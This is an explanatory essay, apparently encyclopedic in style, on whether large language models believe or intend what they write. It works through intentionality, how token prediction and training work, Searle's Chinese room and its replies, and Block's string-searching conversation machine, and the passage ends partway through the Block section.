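# Do large language models mean what they write? Searle, Block and the question of intentionality

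## What it would be to have an attitude toward one's own words

A large language model is a computer system that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on such models. People type questions and read replies that look like the statements of somebody who believes them and meant to make them. Whether anybody or anything believes and means them is a question for the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of language, and it is older than the technology. The American philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program could never by itself be enough for understanding. A year later Ned Block argued that a machine could in principle hold a sensible conversation with no intelligence at all.

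Take a very ordinary exchange. A user asks a language model for the capital of Spain, and the model answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." (The verb "answers" describes the output and assumes nothing about a mind behind it.) Someone who wonders whether the model means what it has written could be wondering about any of four things:

- Does the sentence have its literal meaning, the one it has in English whoever utters it?
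- Does the model have any attitudes at all? An attitude, in the philosophers' sense, is a state such as believing, wanting or intending, with a content that fits into a that-clause or a to-clause: believing that it is raining, wanting to leave.
- Does the model believe this sentence?
- Did the model intend to write it?

A sign in a museum bears the same sentence. The words have their usual meaning, but the sign has no attitudes, so it neither believes the sentence nor intended it. Somebody at the museum presumably believed and intended it, and a visitor who asks what the sign is meant to convey is asking about that person.

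A parrot is a harder case. Its owner has taught it to squawk the six words in return for a nut. If any animal has attitudes, the parrot does, since it wants the nut and may well squawk to get it. But it has no belief about Spain, and if it intends anything, it intends to make a noise. An English speaker in the room will still understand the words. Philosophers disagree about whether the squawk itself has the sentence's literal meaning or the listener supplies it.

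A speaker can also have either the belief or the intention without the other. Suppose a man wrongly thinks that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and, to make a tourist look foolish, tells her that Madrid is. He intends to say the sentence but believes it is false. A geography teacher who mumbles the same sentence while asleep has believed it for forty years but does not intend to say it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes the sentences people utter from the acts they perform by uttering them, such as requests, warnings and promises. It uses the example of a sleep-talker to show that uttering a sentence is not enough to perform one of those acts.

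Now suppose an actor plays the teacher on stage. The line has its literal meaning, and the actor has many attitudes, happens to believe that Madrid is the capital, and intended to speak the words. The answer to all four questions is yes, but he still has not told anyone anything. He would have said "Lisbon" if the script had read "Lisbon", so his belief played no part in what he said. The same could be true of a language model. Even if there were a belief somewhere inside the system, we could learn little about the sentence from it unless it helped produce the sentence.

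The four questions are not independent. Believing and intending are attitudes, so a model without attitudes neither believes the sentence nor intended it. But a model with some attitudes might still neither believe the sentence nor have intended it, as with the parrot.

### Intentionality, and why it is wider than intending

Beliefs, wants and intentions are all about something, a feature philosophers call intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere* and the image of a mind aimed at a target like a drawn bow. Its modern use comes from Franz Brentano, who in 1874 made this directedness the mark of the mental. Not every state of mind obviously has it. Searle counts beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional,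 but not undirected anxiety and depression, which need not be about anything.

Intending is only one of the states that have intentionality, although the word "intentionality" suggests doing things on purpose. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, says that intentions are examples of intentionality "and nothing more", no more essential to it than beliefs or judgements are. Intentions differ from these other states in their role in bringing about action. So the claim that a language model has states about Madrid is separate from the claim that it set out to write a sentence about Madrid, and there could be excellent evidence for the first and none for the second.

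Speaks points out that the name "Zeus" has intentionality although there is no Zeus for it to be about; it purports to refer, but fails. A belief has a content as well as objects it concerns. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist, and the sentence "Lionel Jospin is a Socialist" gives the content of her belief. Two beliefs can concern the same object and still differ in content. Ava can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is shining if she does not know that both names refer to the same planet. Similarly, someone who does not know where the Prado is can believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain without believing that the city with the Prado in it is the capital of Spain.

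Two attitudes can have the same content but differ in what they require of the world. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man shops with a list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the checkout the two lists match, but the man is supposed to buy what is on his list, while the detective is supposed to record what the man buys. If the man buys margarine and his own list says "butter", the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective's list says "butter", the mistake is in the list.

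Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Belief is like the detective's list. In *Direction of Fit*, Kissine (2007) gives the example of someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow, who takes tomorrow's weather as given and expects the belief to fit it. Wanting and intending are like the husband's list, since the world has to change to match them. Each of these states has conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever must be the case for a belief to be true, a desire to be fulfilled, or an agent to have carried out an intention.

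In the exchange about Spain, the belief and the intention have different contents. If the model believes its sentence, the belief is about a city, and it is satisfied if Madrid is the capital of Spain. If the model intended to write the sentence, the intention is about some words, and it is satisfied if the intention causes those words to appear. If Spain moved its capital to Valencia, the belief would become false, but the intention would still be satisfied. A typing error would leave the belief true and the intention unsatisfied. In *What is Language?*, Searle (2009) connects the two in his account of speech, in which a speaker imposes one set of conditions on another: the speaker produces the words on purpose, and the words in turn have a condition under which they are true.

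Things other than mental states can be about something. In two examples from Speaks, the blue line on a map of South Bend, Indiana, is about the St. Joseph River, and the needle of a petrol gauge is about the amount of fuel in the tank. The usual explanation is that their intentionality is derived from that of the people who draw maps, build gauges and read them. Original intentionality does not need to be explained by the intentionality of something else, and on a widely held view only mental states have it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Searle holds that linguistic meaning is derived from the more basic intentionality of the mind or brain.

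Some talk of beliefs and wants attributes no real intentionality, either original or derived. People say that a door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, or that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. Searle regards these as metaphors that come naturally because tools extend our own purposes. He later called this as-if intentionality and used thirst to illustrate how it differs from the other two kinds. A man who has drunk nothing all day is thirsty, and his state has original intentionality. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" really does mean that, but its meaning is derived. A lawn that nobody has watered for a week is "thirsty" only figuratively.

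Derived and as-if intentionality are easy to confuse because artefacts are the standard examples of both. The test is whether there is a content to get wrong. Someone who translates the French sentence as "I am hungry" has mistaken its meaning, whereas someone who denies that the lawn is thirsty has made no mistake. In the exchange about Spain, the sentence on the screen could have intentionality derived from English speakers, while the states of the network that produced it had none, or only the as-if kind. Some of those states could also be about Madrid in their own right. Daniel Dennett has long attacked the distinction between original and derived intentionality, but most of the dispute over machines uses it.

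### How a language model produces the sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain." might become seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. When a user sends a question, software adds markers showing who wrote each turn and passes the whole conversation to the network as a single sequence of tokens. The reply continues that sequence.

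The network converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, which starts out the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention blends information from other tokens into each token's vector, giving more weight to the tokens that matter in the context. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". In the question about Spain, attention can bring information from both "capital" and "Spain" to the last position in the text, where the network uses it to predict the next token.

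The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes, and they depend on the text it is processing. Its weights, which determine how each layer transforms its input, are set during training and stay the same for every conversation.

From the vector at the last position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, then

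p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the text "The capital of Spain is", the result might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Madrid | 0.90 |
| a | 0.03 |
| the | 0.02 |
| located | 0.01 |
| Barcelona | 0.01 |
| all other tokens together | 0.03 |

A separate step then selects one token. The simplest rule, and the one Millière and Buckner describe, is to take the most probable. Developers often have the software draw at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities, and "Barcelona" would then come up about once in a hundred draws. They can also adjust the temperature, a number T that divides every score before the softmax. Setting T to 0.5 is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which raises "Madrid" to about 0.998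 and lowers "Barcelona" to about one in eight thousand. The activations behind the table are the same at either temperature. A false answer can therefore come from an unlucky draw, even when nothing inside the network differs from runs that gave a true answer.

The software adds each selected token to the text, and the network then processes the longer sequence to give probabilities for the next one. This loop runs until the software selects a special token that marks the end of the reply. Many current models use the same loop to generate a long stretch of working text before the visible answer.

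Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first token of a reply has a 0.50 probability of being "The" and a 0.45 probability of being "Madrid". The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If each of the six tokens after "Madrid" has a probability of 0.98, the reply "Madrid is the capital of Spain." has a probability of 0.45 × 0.98⁶, or about 0.40. In many other runs, the user will by chance read "The capital of Spain is Madrid." instead. So if the model intended anything here, it may have intended to name the right city without having a particular sentence in mind, as people often do when they speak.

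The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in a body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. A loss function measures how badly it did. The usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "Madrid" and the network gave "Madrid" a probability of 0.90, the loss is about 0.11; if it gave 0.10, the loss is about 2.3. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at conversation. Given the question about Spain, it may well continue with a question about France, since lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

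Later training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of prompts with suitable responses. Then they have people compare several responses to the same prompt and judge which is better. In the classic version of this method, developers use these rankings to train a second network to predict how people would rate a response. The language model generates whole replies, the second network scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the human judgements with an automatic check that the answer is correct or the code runs.

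All of this training works on text. Pretraining favours whatever came next in the training text, and training on human rankings favours whatever the raters liked. The answer "Madrid" does well by both standards, but a false answer may too if most writers or raters are mistaken. Automatic checks are stricter, though they test the result and not whether the model believes it.

The redescription fallacy, as Millière and Buckner call it, is to infer that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot believe or intend anything. The inference fails because later training optimises for things other than prediction, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. A network that reliably gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.90 must have something in it that connects Spain with Madrid. Researchers have to examine the trained network to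 find out what that is, because the training objective does not specify it.

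## Searle's Chinese room and what it proves

Programmers wrote the rules by hand for the programs that Searle discussed in 1980, so nobody had to search those programs for hidden structure. His main example came from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and walks out in a rage without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will answer that he did not. Schank's program could print the same answer because its programmers had given it a "script", a stock of general information about what happens in restaurants.

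Some researchers took this to mean that the program understood the story. Searle called their position strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that the program also explains how people understand. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for testing hypotheses about the mind. He chose Schank's work because he knew it best, but he meant his argument to cover any program.

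### The man in the room

Searle proposes to test theories of mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory says. He imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and could not tell the characters from Japanese ones or from meaningless squiggles. He then gets a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. He identifies the symbols entirely by their shapes, which is all he means by calling them "formal". He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

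The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. Nobody reading his answers from outside could tell that he understands only one of the languages. The English questions matter to the argument because they let the man compare the two cases himself, and he can tell that he understands English but not Chinese.

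Suppose the rules lead the man in the room to write the Chinese for "Madrid is the capital of Spain". He may well believe this, and he intends to copy out certain shapes. But he does not know that the shapes are about Madrid, his belief did not cause him to write them, and he did not intend to tell anyone anything about Spain.

Searle rejected strong AI's claim that the computer understands the Chinese stories, because in the room he has everything the program could give a computer and still doesn't understand the stories. He was more cautious about strong AI's other claim, that the program explains human understanding. He said nobody had given a reason to think that a program is at work when he understands English, but he did not claim to have shown that none is.

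Searle agreed with critics that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he understood no Chinese at all, and he needed only one clear case of not understanding for his argument.

### From the story to an argument

The abstract of the paper rests everything on two propositions. One is that certain processes in the brain are enough to produce intentionality, which Searle took to be an empirical fact. The other is that running a program is never enough by itself, and the Chinese room is his argument for it. From the two together he drew three consequences:

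- The brain does not produce intentionality by running a program.
- Anything that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain.
- Nobody could create intentionality just by designing programs, since they would also have to duplicate those causal powers.

The first of these does follow, because if running a program is not enough to produce intentionality, it cannot fully explain how the brain produces it. Searle called the claim about causal powers trivial, but his premise about the brain covers only what is enough for intentionality, not what is necessary. (Boiling an egg is enough to cook it, but so is frying it.) The claim is trivial only if having "causal powers equal to those of the brain" is just being able to produce intentionality, and then it means only that whatever can produce intentionality can produce it.

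Searle later recast the argument in numbered steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the version of 1984, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is enough for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are enough for them.

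Syntax here covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining and replacing them, while semantics is what the symbols mean. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *Searle*, a set of lecture notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, supports this premise on the grounds that the same syntactic system allows any number of interpretations. For example, an electronic gate might have a high output voltage only when both of its inputs are high. This gate computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if a high voltage stands for "false", and nothing in the gate favours either reading. This supports the premise well for a formal system considered in the abstract, but less well for a running machine connected to other things, because those connections might favour one reading.

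Searle sometimes called the third premise a simple logical truth. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, objects that merely asserting it would assume what the argument has to prove, so the thought experiment must support it. But the thought experiment shows only that one man lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. Concluding that syntax is not enough for meaning requires a further premise, that if the man lacks those states, then syntax is not enough for them. Much of the debate since 1980 has been about whether that premise is true.

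### If the man does not understand, does anything else?

According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols. Ned Block, who agreed with Searle that good conversation does not prove intelligence, was among the first to press this reply.

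Searle found the idea so implausible that he was embarrassed to answer it. He replied by having the man memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The man can then leave the room and work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that the system does not understand Chinese either.

Copeland argues in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that Searle's original argument is invalid because it goes from a premise about the man to a conclusion about the system he belongs to. In the same way, a company may have sold many pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner has never sold any. If the man memorises the rules, the system is inside him, so the argument needs a different premise, which Copeland calls the Part-Of principle. Under this principle, if a person cannot do something, no part of that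 person can do it.

Searle gives no argument for the principle, and Copeland offers a counterexample. Copeland imagines researchers who kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without impairing any of his faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future, and the researchers connect that area of his brain to a keyboard and a screen. The man doesn't understand the proofs that appear on the screen and can't prove the theorems himself, even though a part of him can.

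If Searle said that the man can prove the theorems because a part of him can, he would have to disregard the man's sincere denial. He would then also have to disregard the other man's denial that he understands Chinese, and his argument depends on that denial.

A better defence would restrict the principle to understanding. Mindless devices can prove theorems, so perhaps a part of a man can prove what he cannot, but no part of him can understand what he does not. Copeland doubts that the restriction helps, and imagines researchers who get a man's liver to emulate a brain. Anyone who already agrees with Searle will deny that the liver understands anything, but they still need a reason to accept the restricted principle. Searle cannot argue that only whole persons understand things, because, as Copeland notes, he was willing to say that his brain understands English. Evidence from real brains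 does not obviously support the principle either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Roger Sperry's experiments on people with split brains, which suggest that one head may contain two centres of consciousness, only one of which controls speech.

So "the man does not understand" does not entail "no system in him understands". Copeland does not claim that the system understands, and in the case of Schank's program he thinks it does not.

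Searle considered the possibility that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about the symbols, and the dispute is over whether the subsystem knows more. His better reply is that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand things too, since we can describe digestion as information processing. This is a fair reply to anyone who says the system must understand Chinese because it gives the right answers, but it gives us no reason to think the system doesn't understand Chinese.

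### A mind other than the man's

According to the virtual-mind reply, running the program might create a new mind that understands Chinese, distinct from the man and from the system as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reply to 1980 commentaries by Marvin Minsky and by Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. The encyclopedia compares such minds to characters in a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console cannot be both clever and stupid, so neither character is the console.

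David Cole developed the reply by asking what a full conversation with the room would be like. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about restaurants. A program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers would not be true of Searle, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, reporting different memories and denying that it knew Chinese. Cole concludes that if anyone in this story understands Chinese, it is not Searle.

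That is enough to block Searle's inference, because the man's ignorance would then not be evidence about whether somebody else understands. But it gives us no reason to believe that there is somebody else. The narrator of a novel may differ from the novelist in height and opinions, and nobody thinks that the novelist created a second mind by writing the book. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person carrying out an algorithm could produce an understanding that does not affect their own consciousness. He may be right, but plenty of philosophers do not share his reaction, and the thought experiment gives us no way to settle the matter.

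Shaffer thinks that the usual versions of the systems reply beg the question just as Searle's premise does, and he offers a more modest version. He imagines a world much like ours except that, by a law of nature, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The man in the room could be just as ignorant there as in Searle's story, even though a richer system of syntax would produce understanding. If such a world is possible, the man's ignorance does not logically entail that syntax is insufficient for understanding.

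I take it that Searle can live with this.

In Shaffer's world, syntax produces meaning only with the help of an extra law of nature, which is consistent with Searle's claim that a program is not enough by itself. A defender of strong AI would also want a reason to believe that our world has such a law.

The room refutes one version of strong AI, which holds that anyone or anything that carries out the program comes to understand Chinese by doing so. The man carries it out and understands no Chinese. A few critics reply that he might understand it without being aware that he does, but if he were hungry and given a Chinese menu, he would not know which dish was the hamburger. His ignorance does not refute the view that running the program creates understanding somewhere, though perhaps not in the man.

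### Robots and simulated brains

The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, holds that a program could understand if its computer were put inside a robot that had a television camera for eyes, could move its arms and legs, and could deal with actual hamburgers. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has already given up on strong AI, since understanding would then depend on causal relations with the world as well as on a program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He sees nothing through the camera and is still only matching shapes.

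His first point is correct. His second has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because it tells us what the man knows, and the question was about the robot. Jerry Fodor, whose response the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. A little man passing symbols along inside the robot's head is presumably not the right connection. It does not follow that there is no right connection, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what it was. (How symbols come to be connected with things is known as the problem of symbol grounding.)

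In another reply, the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. Searle found this an odd suggestion for a believer in strong AI to make, since the appeal of strong AI was that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He answered by imagining that the man in the room operates water pipes instead of handling symbols, opening and closing valves according to the English rules. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could in principle work the whole system in his imagination.

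The man's ignorance hardly matters in this version, as he is only turning taps. The argument persuades people because they think plumbing cannot understand anything, and that intuition may be unreliable. Leibniz observed that if we could enlarge a thinking machine and walk around inside it as if it were a mill, we would see only parts pushing one another. We would learn no more by walking through an enlarged brain, but Searle was sure that brains understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point in 1990. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, because the magnet is moving far too slowly to make visible light. It would be a mistake to conclude that light does not consist of electromagnetic waves. Similarly, one man turning taps might be a poor guide to what billions of synapses do.

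The Churchlands' example shows only that the intuition could be wrong, not that it is. Critics of Searle have tried to go further with cases in which a brain is gradually replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient called Otto, whose neurons fail one after another. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that behaves in exactly the same way, and Searle controls all the replacements by radio from his room. Otto's behaviour never changes. If he ends up meaning nothing by his words, when did he stop, and would he notice? Searle could answer that understanding fades gradually, as hair thins into baldness, with no first moment at which it is gone. But he would also have to accept that Otto goes on sincerely insisting that he understands everything, and that nothing in the workings of his brain shows him he is wrong. That is possible, but it is a lot to accept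 in order to hold that understanding depends on what a brain is made of.

### The robot that seems to have a mind

Another reply to Searle combines the previous three. A robot has a computer in its skull that simulates a whole human brain, its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, and we are to judge it as a single system. Searle conceded that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that such a robot had intentionality, so long as we knew nothing more about it. Its looks and behaviour would be enough to persuade us, whether or not it simulated a brain. But once we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour, he argued, we would give up the supposition and think of the robot as an ingenious mechanical dummy.

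Searle's robot example cannot support the Chinese room argument, because it depends on that argument's conclusion. Searle reasons that we ascribe beliefs and wants to the robot to explain what it does, and that the program explains this without them. But a complete account of a person's neurons might also explain everything the person does, and we would not conclude that people have no beliefs. We would say that the neurons and the beliefs are parts of the same explanation. To treat the robot differently, we must already think that a program cannot give rise to beliefs in the way that neurons can.

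Searle's comparison with animals is more helpful. He thought that we ascribe intentionality to apes and dogs because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are. Finding a computer in the robot's head would remove the second reason. That should make us less confident that the robot has a mind, but it would not give us a reason to believe that it has none.

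The other-minds reply is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves just as well, we ought to say that it understands too. Searle answered that the issue is what we ascribe to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He is right that behaviour is evidence of understanding but is not the same thing, and the Chinese room illustrates the difference.

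But the question of evidence remains. Searle allowed that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of quite different stuff from ours. If some Martians landed and began to chat in fluent English, we would surely take them to understand us long before anybody had examined their brains, and it is not clear what we could find in an unfamiliar kind of brain that would change our minds. If we found what looked like a program, Searle would tell us to stop attributing understanding to them. But he also held that our own brains run any number of programs, so finding one in a Martian could not settle whether it understands.

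### The causal powers of brains and of running programs

Searle believed that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, likely to depend on its biochemistry just as lactation and photosynthesis do. Nobody expects to get milk from a computer simulation of lactation, or to get wet in a simulated rainstorm, and he saw no more reason to expect understanding from a simulation of understanding. He argued that a formal program has no causal powers except to produce the next stage of the program when the machine is running, and that only something with causal powers equal to those of the brain could have intentionality.

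Several critics replied that a running program is more than syntax. Daniel Dennett noted that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause anything, even a simple addition. When a computer runs it, physical states cause other physical states, as they do in a brain. David Chalmers made the point with a parody of Searle's argument, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

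The parody shows that Searle's numbered argument slips from programs in the abstract to programs that a machine is running. But it also suggests a reply for Searle, since a cook who follows the recipe with sand instead of flour will not get a cake. His objection to stones and water pipes was that they are the wrong stuff for a mind. Chalmers would have to say that a mind, unlike a cake, needs only the right organisation, whatever it is made of.

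In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions with which a person who knows nothing about chess could produce chess moves. The moves are real and can win a real game, even if the person thinks of them as meaningless marks. A simulated game of chess therefore seems to be a game of chess, unlike a simulated storm, which is not a storm. Searle would not have found this troubling, since he allowed that his adding machine could calculate and denied that it had any intentionality. But the comparison does show that simulating some things produces the real thing and simulating others does not, so we cannot find out whether understanding is like chess or like milk by thinking about rainstorms.

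Searle's reply to the point about causal structure was that whatever causal properties a computer has, we can always run the same program on something else that lacks them. He concluded that those properties have nothing to do with the program. This argument works for properties that vary between machines, such as the chemistry of silicon, but not for those that all machines running the program share. Any such machine must have a certain causal pattern, in which its states bring one another about and different inputs would have led to different states. Searle's evidence that this pattern is not enough for understanding comes from the man in the room and the water pipes, and we have seen that neither case is decisive.

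In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that syntax itself exists only relative to an observer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that one could assign a computational interpretation to anything, even the molecules in a wall. Block and Chalmers replied that a wall does not run a word processor, because it would not respond to different inputs as a word processor does. But if Searle was right, "it only manipulates symbols" would describe how we interpret a computer, not the computer itself. The computer itself would be a physical system with causes and effects, and we could not infer from any premise about syntax whether such a system has intentionality.

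Requiring a system to have causal powers equal to the brain's does not help us decide whether a machine has intentionality. If this means the power to produce intentionality, the requirement only restates the question. If it means having the brain's chemistry, Searle's own remarks about Martians count against it. He did not identify any other power that we could look for in a machine.

### Not sufficient and absent

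Searle held that machines can think, although he is sometimes taken to have argued the opposite. Near the end of the paper, he wrote that a machine could obviously think, because we are machines and we think. He thought a man-made machine could too if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and perhaps even if it worked on other chemical principles. He also accepted that a digital computer could think, if a digital computer is anything that we can correctly describe as running a program, since that description fits us as well. He answered no only when he asked whether something could think solely because it was running the right program.

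Searle also had little objection to what he called the many-mansions reply, which holds that engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality requires. His only complaint was that the reply redefines artificial intelligence as whatever artificially produces thought, and so abandons the precise claim he had set out to refute.

These answers leave a gap that is easy to miss. On Searle's view the brain runs programs, running programs is not enough for intentionality, and the brain has intentionality anyway. So if all we know about a computer is that it runs a program, and that this is not enough, we cannot conclude that the computer has no intentionality. Someone who wants that conclusion needs an argument more like this:

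1. Running a program is not by itself enough for intentionality.
2. This computer runs a program.
3. Nothing else about this computer gives it intentionality.
4. Therefore, this computer has no intentionality.

The third step does not follow from the first two, and Searle designed the Chinese room to support the first. He comes close to asserting the third when he says that a computer has "nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing". That is true if we compare programs. But a computer also has its own physical structure, and it may have sensors and a history that the man in the room lacks.

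Some accounts hold that what a mental state is about depends on its history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add. He thought that states get genuine content from natural selection or learning, so most machines only seem to have it. But his account appears to leave room for artificial systems that acquire the right history by learning. Searle did not accept such theories, but the Chinese room does not refute them, because the man was given his rules ready-made and never learned how the symbols relate to anything outside the room.

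For Schank's program the third step is very plausible. People wrote its script about restaurants and interpreted its answers. Without them, it is hard to find anything that would connect its symbol for a hamburger with hamburgers. Stones and thermostats are easier still, since we can explain everything they do without mentioning beliefs, and anyone who says they have beliefs should explain why. The robot is different, because Searle agreed that its behaviour would at first make it rational to ascribe intentionality to it. If we learned that it ran a program, we would know that the first two steps apply to it. To establish the third, we would have to examine the rest of the robot, with some account of what to look for.

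## Block's string-searching machine and what it proves

If we opened a robot's head and found only an enormous store of ready-made responses, we would have a much better reason to deny that it thinks than the bare fact that it runs a program. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine of roughly this kind to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though one is fully intelligent and the other not at all.

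"Intelligent" here means something like having thought or reason, rather than being clever, so even a very dull person counts as intelligent.

### Conversation as a definition of intelligence

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. Some people have defined intelligence as passing this test, and Block begins by improving that definition as much as he can.

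Taken literally, the definition makes the test infallible, so a machine that failed because of a blown fuse would count as unintelligent and one that passed by a fluke would count as intelligent. It is better to define intelligence as a disposition to pass, which a machine can have and still fail a particular test.

Another problem is that a simple program can fool the judge. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, from 1966, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it ranked "father" above "everybody" and might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can also be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because it writes like a machine.

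Block therefore removes the judge from the definition of intelligence. Behaviourists hold that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves or would behave. Block doubts that they can say what makes a reply sensible without relying on the idea of intelligence, but he grants for the sake of argument that they can. Intelligence is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that no judge happened to think of.

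A disposition concerns what a system would output for a given input. Many intelligent people have no disposition to answer sensibly. For example, a paralysed woman cannot answer, and a prisoner who wants his guards to think him a fool will not. Both still have the capacity to answer sensibly, because a capacity depends on internal conditions as well as on the input. The woman would answer sensibly if her muscles worked, and the prisoner would if he wanted to. The final version of the definition therefore identifies intelligence with the *capacity* to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, which Block calls the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence.

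Block improves the definition on his opponents' behalf because the usual objections to behaviourism fail against the improved version. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that nobody can define a man's desire by his behaviour, because his behaviour also depends on his beliefs. A man who wants an ice cream cone will leave the one in front of him alone if he thinks it is axle grease. Hilary Putnam had imagined perfect actors who feel pain but never show it, and one can also imagine actors who show pain but never feel it.

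These are good objections to behaviourism about desire and pain. But it is much harder to conceive of someone perfectly pretending to be intelligent, since keeping up the pretence through every possible conversation would seem to require intelligence. To refute the definition, Block has to describe something that has the capacity but lacks intelligence.

### How the machine works

A typist can type only so many letters in an hour, so the number of different series of sentences they could type in that time is finite, though unimaginably large. Some of these series read as conversations in which at least one party always says something sensible. Block calls these sensible strings and imagines a large, clever and well-funded team listing them all. He suggests that the team might make the conversations convincing by writing every reply as one particular person would, such as his Aunt Bertha.

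The machine needs only this list and a way to search it:

1. The user types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The user types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

It carries on in the same way until the hour is up.

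Suppose the user asks for the capital of Spain. The machine happens to pick a string that continues with "Madrid. Are you planning a trip?" The user types "No, I'm doing a crossword." The machine discards every string that does not begin with this exact exchange, picks one of those that remain, and types "How many letters do you need?" When the user types "Six", the machine searches again and picks a string that continues with "Then it fits."

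A programmer counted the letters in "Madrid", possibly years ago, and wrote a different continuation for users who type "Seven". The machine has only checked whether one series of letters is the same as another, though the user will naturally assume that it counted them.

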